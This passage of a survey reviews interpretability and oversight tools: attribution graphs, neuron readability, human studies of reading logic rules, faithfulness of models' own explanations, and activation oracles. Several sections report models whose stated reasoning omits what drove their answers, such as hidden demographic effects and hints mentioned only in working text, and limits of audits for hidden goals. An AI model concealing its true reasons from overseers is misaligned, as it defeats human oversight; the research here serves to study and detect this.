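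Pruned graphs are often much larger than this one, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand. For the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", the 18-layer model had three features for the word "Digital", each responding to different capitalisation and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the task, so the researchers treated the three as one. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough.

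This step makes the diagram readable, but nobody has measured what it loses. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simplified diagrams, which leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features indicating that the prompt is about arithmetic. The scores of 0.80 and 0.61 are for the graph before simplification, which few people could follow.

The method also takes time and computing power. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and more time for interventions. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, though the same transcoder can then be used for any number of prompts.

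### What the graphs miss, and later improvements

Frozen attention hides the most important step in some tasks. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that features on option B led to the answer "B". It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns. With such a graph, an overseer could trace where information went but not why the model moved it there. In July 2025 Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs (*Transformer Circuits Thread*).

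Error nodes can also hide much of a computation. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may answer a question only because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

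The cross-layer design can also make a computation look shorter than it is. On one prompt, the average path from prompt to answer was 3.7 steps with an ordinary transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with the cross-layer version. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the original model may take the longer route. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a toy model of logical functions whose true circuit was known. The transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers, and the penalty on active features encouraged this. In the Dallas case, where the question was how many steps the model takes, the graph showed an intermediate step and an intervention confirmed it. But in such cases, a graph without an intermediate step would be poor evidence that the model had used a shortcut.

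Anthropic has since published its own toy study of unfaithful transcoders and described a new type of transcoder built from sparse mixtures of linear transforms. Other groups have made the method available for open models. Neuronpedia describes the Circuit Tracer library, which covers models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and another library by the research group EleutherAI.

Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the graphs in safety audits. An auditor might use them to find a hidden goal by luck, but there is a significant chance of missing it, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

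### Labels and their guarantees

Every conclusion from a graph also depends on the labels of its features. To label a feature, a researcher looks at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but found human-written labels more reliable.

The researchers could check their labels for addition features by plotting each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature as marking sums that end in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels for vaguer ideas, such as kinds of refusal, to be worse. Labels can also be too broad. No single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", so a feature labelled "say 'during'" would be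 active on only some of them.

Statistical guarantees for labels came in December 2025 from Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They treat labelling as a search for the concept that agrees best with a neuron's activity over a set of test images. With n randomly drawn images and C candidate labels, the measured accuracy of every label is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

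√( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

of its true accuracy. For 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 2.3 percentage points. The label that scores best on the test images is then at most 4.6 points worse than the best candidate.

However, accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. A neuron active on 5 percent of images agrees about 95 percent of the time with an unrelated concept that appears in 0.1 percent, because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent. A better measure is how often the neuron is more active on an image with the concept than on one without it. But only about 10 of the 10,000 images would contain such a rare concept, so the margin grows to 73 points and the bound becomes vacuous.

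Yan and colleagues also test whether a label is stable. They resample the test images 100 times, with repeats allowed, label the neuron on each sample, and collect the most frequent labels until they cover 95 of the 100 results. They prove a minimum probability that this set contains the right label, provided it is among the candidates and scores clearly higher than the others. In their example of a chest X-ray model, a neuron thought to detect cloudy lungs actually responds to a hospital's markings. The guarantee wouldn't expose this error if nobody had listed hospital markings as a candidate.

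The experiments covered only image classifiers, though the mathematics also applies to features learned by sparse autoencoders. The guarantee covers when a feature is active but not what the network then does with it, which only interventions can test.

### Are native neurons already readable?

The errors in replacement models are justified only if the original neurons are too hard to read. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the neurons are not too hard to read. His earlier work on InceptionV1 had helped establish the opposite view.

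Cammarata now blames that network's confusing late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found that at least 99 percent of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes also remained readable. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts as superposition would predict.

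For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately and finds that about 90 percent of these sides have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He argues that many apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's role gradually expands. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job.

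Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, another model could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95 percent accuracy. When the neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The simulation is the stronger result, because a rough description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from random text.

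Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributed "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

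Newsroom America (2026), a news site, reports two early objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent, because a researcher could label nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

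A more specific problem is that a graph of neurons would be much larger than a graph of transcoder features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. Goodfire's test on Qwen kept 320 neurons per token in each layer, whereas Haiku's transcoder uses an average of 235 features across all its layers. These are different models, however, and the neurons preserve more of the original's behaviour than the features do.

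testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that how readable a neuron seems depends on the prompts used to test it. Descriptions based on ordinary text may fail on unusual prompts, and overseers are often most concerned about those.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had compared the two approaches directly on the 18-layer model. They found that transcoders beat neurons on every measure they used, even after they set weak neuron activations to zero. The result predates Goodfire's labelling methods and comes from a small research model. The measures also don't capture one advantage of neurons. Because neurons are the model's own parts, a graph that included all of them would need no error nodes for a transcoder's mistakes. But pruning that graph to a readable size would again leave part of the computation unexplained.

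## People who read logical rules and explanations

A seven-line program or a pruned attribution graph fits on a page, but only an experiment with readers can show whether an overseer can use it. Logical rules are a good test case because every symbol has an exact meaning, and many researchers have assumed that this makes the rules easy for people to check. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of languages for stating what must happen over time. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors. In the 2023 paper's own experiment, participants judged the rules correctly 45 percent of the time.

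### A temporal-logic rule for a robot

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measurements that change over time, such as a robot's position. The operator G ("globally") means that a condition holds at every moment of an interval, and F ("finally") means that it holds at one or more moments. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

Suppose a robot starts in column 1, row 1 of a grid and has 30 steps to reach a flag in column 5, row 1. A red player stands still in column 3, row 1 and tags the robot if it comes within one square, diagonals included. Someone proposes to constrain the robot with the rule

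F₀₋₃₀ (x = 5 ∧ y = 1) ∧ G₀₋₃₀ (x ≠ 3 ∨ y ≥ 3),

where x is the column and y the row. In words, the robot must be at the flag at some time in the 30 steps, and at all times it must be either outside column 3 or in row 3 or higher.

A rule is valid only if every route that obeys it wins. This one is invalid because it lets the robot begin by stepping to column 2, row 1, where the red player tags it. A reader may instead picture the robot climbing to row 3, crossing over the red player and coming down to the flag, a route that obeys the rule and wins. To be valid, the rule would have to keep the robot in row 3 or higher throughout columns 2 to 4.

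### The first experiment

The 62 participants came from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and from research groups in formal methods, the field that specifies and checks systems mathematically. After a tutorial and practice questions, each judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. Each case had a starting position in a capture-the-flag game and a rule for the blue team, which had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red agents, who never moved. Participants could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan.

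The rules appeared in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second translated the symbols into English, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented. The third was a decision tree.

Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer and averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give about 33 percent. But half of the 60 rules were valid, so a person who approved every rule without reading it would have averaged about 50 percent.

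The format made no detectable difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Participants did say they preferred the English version. The complexity of a rule didn't clearly matter either, but the rules were all fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match between the two rankings. Siu and colleagues lowered some self-ratings of familiarity when a participant's comments showed a misunderstanding, such as counting everyday arithmetic as formal logic. Education was a significant factor when the analysis accounted for the other factors, but its simple correlation with the score was not significant. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and were no less confident when they were wrong.

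Participants were biased towards approving rules, which is the most worrying result for an overseer. They were right significantly more often than wrong about valid rules, but wrong significantly more often than right about rules that allowed the blue team to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it, as did the reader who pictured the robot crossing above the red player. Someone who checks rules this way will miss cases where the rules allow a loss.

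Siu and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier study of people trained in linear temporal logic, a related language. Those participants had the easier task of judging whether a single run obeyed a rule, and they did better overall. The only cases where right answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones were runs that broke the rule.

### Active learning and feedback

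If readers stop at the first winning plan, making them explore more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested this with active learning, a teaching method in which students work on a problem instead of only reading about it. Participants in two groups steered an agent around a grid and recorded its routes. They had to supply three routes that obeyed a rule and won before calling it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. One group received no feedback on its routes, while for the other a program rejected any route that broke the rule. A control group only read the rules and answered.

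Fifty-five people completed the experiment, but the main comparison excludes four who thought aloud. Everyone judged ten rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50 percent. The rules used words such as "always" and "eventually" in place of symbols, but they were longer than in the first experiment, at 43 to 97 symbols. The averages in the table exclude people who gave up, such as those in the control group who spent less than a minute per question.

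| Group | Participants | Gave up | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Active learning, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each group did better than chance, but the groups did not differ significantly from one another. However, each group had only about 14 people, so the 5-point gap between reading only and active learning with feedback has a margin of error of about 11 points. The experiment therefore can't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

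The score of 65 percent is well above the earlier 45 percent, but much of the difference comes from having two possible answers instead of three. If people either knew an answer or guessed evenly, they knew about 18 percent of the answers in the first experiment and 30 percent in the second. The rules and the game also differed, so even these adjusted figures can be compared only roughly.

Neither education nor familiarity with formal methods had a significant effect in this experiment, probably because the test was too short to reveal one. If every participant had the same 65 percent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would spread scores on a ten-question test by about 15 points, which is what Hurley and colleagues observed. In the first experiment, which had 30 questions, luck alone would produce a spread of about 9 points, but the actual spread was 20.

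The approval bias did not reappear, since accuracy did not depend significantly on whether a rule was valid. The new design may have discouraged approval, because participants in the active-learning groups needed three routes to approve a rule and only one to reject it. But their routes show that they still made the underlying mistake. On invalid rules, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have supplied routes that obeyed the rule. They understood the rule well enough to follow it but did not find the route that loses. In the grid example, someone could draw three different routes above the red player without noticing the bad first step.

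One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. If it couldn't get tagged, the participant only had to work out whether it would reach the goal in time.

### Letting machines check the rules

People who work in formal methods can reply that nobody should check such rules by hand. A program could almost immediately search every route on a small grid and report the losing one in the example. Verifiers do something similar for images when they prove that a set of pixels guarantees a label.

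Hurley and colleagues accept that a machine could have done their participants' task. They distinguish verification, which asks whether a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which asks whether it does what people want. A machine can verify that a rule guarantees a win only after someone has defined winning. The experiments used a simple definition so that the researchers could mark the answers. It stood in for goals that are harder to write down, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people can't validate a rule against such a simple goal, they are likely to do worse with harder ones. They also cite the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to errors in carrying them out.

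When a program checks a robot's rule against a second formula, a person still has to judge whether that formula is adequate. For example, an engineer might write "never come within one square of a red player" and the program might prove that the rule guarantees it, but someone would still have to notice that one square is too close when the red players can move.

Recent tools are meant to make this judgement easier. Language models can draft a formula from an ordinary sentence, but a person without training can't easily tell whether a well-formed formula has the intended meaning, as *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) acknowledges. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a system that translates the generated formula back into exact plain language, so that the user can compare it with what they wanted and revise the request. The English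 format in the first experiment did not improve accuracy, which is a reason for caution about this approach. Earlier experiments by Rick Vinter and colleagues also found that people reading natural-language specifications tend to rely on everyday habits of interpretation where strict logic is needed.

Another approach replaces the formula with examples. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user who can't write temporal logic labels runs of a delivery robot as acceptable or unacceptable. The user accepts a pickup followed by a delivery and rejects a pickup and delivery at the same moment. The program's current candidate formula requires a delivery after every pickup. It accepts a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, while a rival formula rejects it, so the program shows the user that run. The user rejects the run, and the program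 discards its candidate.

This way, the program finds the case that matters, a task people did badly, and the user judges one concrete run at a time. The user must still label the runs correctly, and the right formula must be among the program's candidates. Experts can also benefit from seeing examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates a safety standard for automated driving into STL. It reports that a tool for displaying what a formula allows helped its authors, who were trained in logic, find gaps between their formulas and what they intended.

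### Longer rules and new concepts

Simpler rules might also be easier to check. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and presented them as a machine's reasons for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked a given one, or said whether changing one fact would change the recommendation. Of 900 people recruited online, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

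The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Readers took roughly 10 seconds longer to answer correctly with 10 lines than with 2, and the effect was statistically significant in one of the two domains. Raising the number of new concepts from one to five caused a larger increase, of about 20 seconds. Repeating the same terms across lines had little effect.

Readers were about 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name and a line of its own than when its definition stayed inside a long line. This raises a concern about explanations that introduce many named parts, as attribution graphs do with their groups of learned features, although Lage and colleagues tested text, not diagrams.

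None of these kinds of complexity significantly changed accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so difficulty probably slowed them down instead. The rules were also short compared with many explanations of networks. Ten lines is much less to read than 224 pixels, a typical size for a guaranteed set on a digit image. The results don't show at what length readers begin to make more mistakes.

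### Removing details and grouping them

If length and new concepts slow readers down, a program could shorten an explanation before anyone reads it. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) compares two ways of doing this in answer set programming, in which a programmer states a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the solutions. In one example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it lives in water or in mud.

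Removal deletes a detail that makes no difference among the cases considered. If all the flowers have spiky leaves, the explanation can omit that detail. Clustering merges details that lead to the same conclusion, so "lives in water" and "lives in mud" become "lives in water or mud".

Both operations preserve the program's answers only for a chosen set of cases, so the shortened explanation is faithful to the program within that set but can be wrong outside it. For example, a flower without spiky leaves would have a scent under the shortened rule but not under the original. Similarly, the simplified networks agreed with the originals only on familiar inputs.

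The experiment used invented rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each domain, participants first saw two positive examples with explanations, such as why a cactus grows slowly. They then classified six new cases without explanations, three positive and three negative, so guessing would give 50 percent. They could also choose "I don't know". One group saw full explanations, one saw clustered explanations, one saw explanations with details removed, and one saw explanations with both changes. The analysis included 99 people, although the reported group sizes of 19, 19, 15 and 44 add up to 97.

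Both groups that saw clustered explanations classified significantly more cases correctly than the group that saw full ones, while removal alone had no significant effect. The evidence is modest, as the overall test only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The two comparisons, at p = 0.009 and 0.016, would not remain significant after a strict correction for all six possible pairs of groups, but they would after a correction for the three comparisons with the full explanations.

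Saribatur and colleagues measured mental effort by answer time. People whose explanations combined clustering and removal answered significantly faster than those given full explanations or explanations with clustering alone. They conclude that removal reduces effort, which fits the comparison with clustering alone. But removal alone did not make people significantly faster, so the gain may depend on combining the two. Neither change significantly affected people's confidence or how useful they found the explanations.

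The success of clustering is compatible with Lage and colleagues' finding that new concepts make explanations harder to use, because the clusters had no new names to learn. Participants read phrases such as "water or mud", much like a definition written out within a long line.

Across all groups, people were right on 82 percent of positive cases and 70 percent of negative ones. Saribatur and colleagues relate this to older findings that negative cases are harder to classify when a rule requires several conditions at once. The difference is in the same direction as the approval bias, but here it could also reflect the learning phase, which contained only positive examples.

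### Rules that describe a classifier

In all of these experiments, the rule was the system, or participants had to treat it as the system, so their mistakes came from reading or reasoning. An explanation of a neural network adds another source of error because it may not match the network. Suppose a program agrees with a network on 90 percent of inputs, the threshold that Huang and colleagues used for their extracted programs, and a reader applies it correctly 80 percent of the time. With two possible outputs and independent errors, the reader will predict the network correctly on about 74 percent of inputs: 72 percent where the program and the reader are both right, and 2 percent where both err and the prediction is still correct. The experiments with symbolic rules measure only the reader's errors.

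Older work tests both parts together by asking people to predict a classifier's output. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) compares anchors with LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers. LIME approximates a classifier near one input by a weighted sum. For "This movie is not bad", it may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader may then wrongly expect "not" to count as positive in "not good". An anchor states a sufficient feature set as a short rule, such as "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". The method uses sampling instead of proof to search for rules that hold for at least 95 percent of altered inputs and, among these, for the rule with the highest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most inputs.

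The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They predicted the outputs of classifiers for people's incomes and for reoffending by released prisoners, each with two possible outputs. They also predicted the answers of a system that answers questions about photographs, choosing from five options. Random guesses would be right 50 percent of the time for the classifiers and 20 percent for the photograph questions. But participants were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know", and Ribeiro and colleagues calculated precision from the attempted predictions alone. The table shows results before any explanation and after one. The figures for all cases are approximate because they are the share attempted multiplied by the precision.

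| Task | Explanation | Attempted | Right when attempted | Right out of all cases | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 80% | 55% | 44% | 30 |
| | LIME | 89% | 68% | 61% | 29 |
| | Anchor | 43% | 100% | 43% | 13 |
| Reoffending | None | 64% | 83% | 53% | 36 |
| | LIME | 55% | 98% | 54% | 25 |
| | Anchor | 25% | 98% | 24% | 14 |
| First photograph | None | 40% | 62% | 24% | 19 |
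| | LIME | 72% | 58% | 41% | 9 |
| | Anchor | 32% | 93% | 30% | 5 |

People with anchors were fast and rarely wrong, largely because they knew when the rule did not apply. But they left most cases unanswered, and people with LIME made more correct predictions in total. Abstaining matters little if an overseer can run the network whenever a rule doesn't apply, but an overseer who must anticipate its behaviour on every input needs LIME's wider coverage. The precision advantage of anchors also varied by task. After a second explanation, precision on the income task was 90 percent with LIME and 87 percent with anchors, but on the reoffending task it was 73 percent with LIME and 96 percent with anchors.

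In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) repeated the comparison on neural networks with stricter controls. They required an answer on every input, so a method could not score well by covering only easy cases. They also used equal numbers of inputs that the network got right and wrong. Otherwise participants could usually predict an accurate network's output by judging for themselves whether a review was favourable, without understanding the network. Participants predicted the network's outputs after seeing examples without explanations, then again after seeing the same examples with explanations. The difference between the two scores measured what the explanations added.

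Before seeing explanations, the 32 students correctly predicted the output of a network that classified film reviews 63 percent of the time, and of one that predicted income 71 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. LIME raised accuracy on income by 11 points, with a margin of error of 9. Anchors raised it by 5 points, also with a margin of 9, so the true effect could be zero or a substantial gain. On film reviews, neither method added more than 2 points. The apparent advantage of anchors in 2018 therefore depended partly on letting people abstain.

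*Beyond Attribution* (2024) reused the original measures with an image-recognition network and 18 graduate students. It built anchors from whole concepts in a picture and reported 8.1 percent higher precision and 3.0 percent higher coverage than with concept-based importance scores.

Readers' ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for these prediction tests. Hase and Bansal combined several kinds of explanation into one, which participants rated among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. Across the methods, ratings did not correspond to how much an explanation helped people predict the effect of a changed input. Researchers now run similar tests on explanations that language models write in plain English, whose fluency could make ratings even less reliable.

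## Plain-language explanations of language models

A language model can explain its own answer in ordinary English, so the reader needs no training in logic and no diagram. However, nothing guarantees that the explanation is true. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can favour explanations that readers find convincing over ones that accurately describe how the model produced its answer.

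### Predicting a model's answer from its own explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tests whether a model's explanations of its own decisions help an observer predict what the model will do. In one task, a language model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. The observer sees the description and the decision, then a description of a second patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The observer predicts the model's decision about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

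The study used seven existing datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas for drivers. Each supplied 1,000 pairs of cases, and every question had two possible answers. The second case in each pair was another entry in the dataset, so the researchers did not have to invent changes that might make no sense. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The observers were five other language models.

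The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent with them, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 33 percent.

Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which is a gain of 11 to 37 percent by the formula. The average gain was 43 percent on the diabetes data and 6 percent on the moral dilemmas. Gains fall short of 100 percent partly because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a gain of 78 percent, compared with 36 percent from its explanations, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of its shortfall.

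Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not actively intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. An overseer who believed the stated principle would have confidently predicted that it would drive on again.

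### Prediction without the cause

Mayne and colleagues treat an explanation as faithful if it should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to be a correct causal abstraction of the computation, the kind of match researchers test by swapping activations. Each stated step must affect the answer, and the explanation must disclose every critical cause.

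An explanation can predict a model's behaviour without identifying its cause. If a bank's model bases its decisions on district but gives income as the reason, and the two usually go together, the explanation will predict most decisions even though income did not cause them.

A control experiment by Mayne and colleagues shows that explanations can improve prediction without reporting what caused the model's answer. They replaced each explanation with one written by another family's model that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first one's computation, so it could only offer a reason that seemed likely. Its explanations still produced gains of 28 to 33 percent, depending on the family, which is about nine tenths of the 30 to 36 percent produced by the originals.

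The remaining 2 to 4 points were consistent across all five families, and Mayne and colleagues interpret them as a sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A simpler possibility is that a model that gives blood pressure a lot of weight also tends to write about blood pressure, without using any knowledge of its own workings. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested for privileged knowledge differently in *Would this change your answer?*, by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour of one of the two. The model predicting itself did no better than the other model trained on the same data.

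For an overseer whose task is prediction, the gain is real whatever its source.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test for omissions by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions without planting hints. They gave seven models 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, and asked for decisions with reasoning.

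Their program first has a language model read 30 of the applications and propose factors that might matter. It then writes two versions of each application, one that includes or strengthens a factor and one that removes or weakens it, and collects a decision on both. Only pairs with different decisions count as evidence. Suppose the two versions get different decisions for 300 loan applications. If the factor is irrelevant, about 150 should win approval only with it and about 150 only without it. A split of 200 to 100 would be very unlikely by chance. The program reports an omission if the split is statistically significant and the model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30 percent of these pairs. Even a remark that the factor is irrelevant counts as citing it.

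All seven models had at least one such factor. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed. In its reasoning on one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The other effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The demographic effects favoured women and minorities, and some models also favoured formal writing or fluent English.

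This is stronger evidence than the planted hints, because the factors resemble those in real applications. The program also did well in a test with known answers. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly, and the program found 34 of the secret ones and flagged none of the open ones. But a language model wrote the altered applications, and some edits may have changed more than the intended factor. A third of the reported effects also have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero, which is surprising after such a strict significance test.

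These findings are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues. An explanation based on debt could help an observer predict nearly every loan decision and still conceal the effect of religion, because religion changes so few decisions. Omitting that effect would hardly change the average gain in predictive accuracy, but a regulator might consider it the most important fact about the model. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) offers a more direct test by comparing the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention.

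The planted-hint studies also show where the information is lost. Reasoning models write a long working text before their visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classified 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model with publicly available weights.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Working text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Working text omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

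*Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar gap: the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of working texts and 28.6 percent of answers. Both figures rely on keywords, so they count mentions of the hint even when the model didn't admit following it. An overseer who can read the working text is much more likely to notice the hint than one who sees only the answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of the working text rather than the original.

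### Activation oracles

Another way to get plain English is to translate the activations themselves. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle receives a prompt such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" with placeholder tokens in front. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

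new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The scaling makes the added activation as large as the one already there.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about hidden instructions given to a model, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the position an activation came from. The researchers knew the right answers from the text that had produced the activations. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one H100 chip.

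The oracles could then recover information that was not in the text. In one test, models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. However, when an overseer asks a new question, nothing checks the answer against the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report that the oracle often guesses wrongly and never learned to express uncertainty.

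*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), reports further problems on reasoning tasks. Of 77 answers from an oracle, 49.4 percent were vague or generic. Others contained invented details. For example, the oracle described the letters of the word BANANA while the model was working on an arrangement of plates. Correct answers can also mislead. Oracles are trained mostly to predict nearby words, so an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as any reader could.

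To separate the two possibilities, Jakkli and colleagues collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that a model had written both when a problem was complete and when a necessary fact was missing. The oracle gave the same verdict in both situations for 53 of the 54 phrases and never identified the missing fact. It did better when the researchers pushed the model's activations slightly towards a pirate's way of speaking, detecting the change before it was visible in the model's writing.

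Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to discourage vague answers and copying. They split a model's reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from the activations in the first. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the oracle still often invents content.

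They also recommend asking the same question ten times. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 47 percent of the time. When at least eight of the ten answers agreed, they were right 94 percent of the time, but only 19 percent of the questions reached that level. Agreement is weaker evidence if the oracle has a fixed bias. In one test by Jakkli and colleagues, an oracle kept predicting "10" and "12" as the answers to arithmetic problems, including one whose answer was −8369.

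### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder has a built-in check that an activation oracle lacks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the squared difference

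‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. If the description omits something important about the activation, the reconstruction should be worse.

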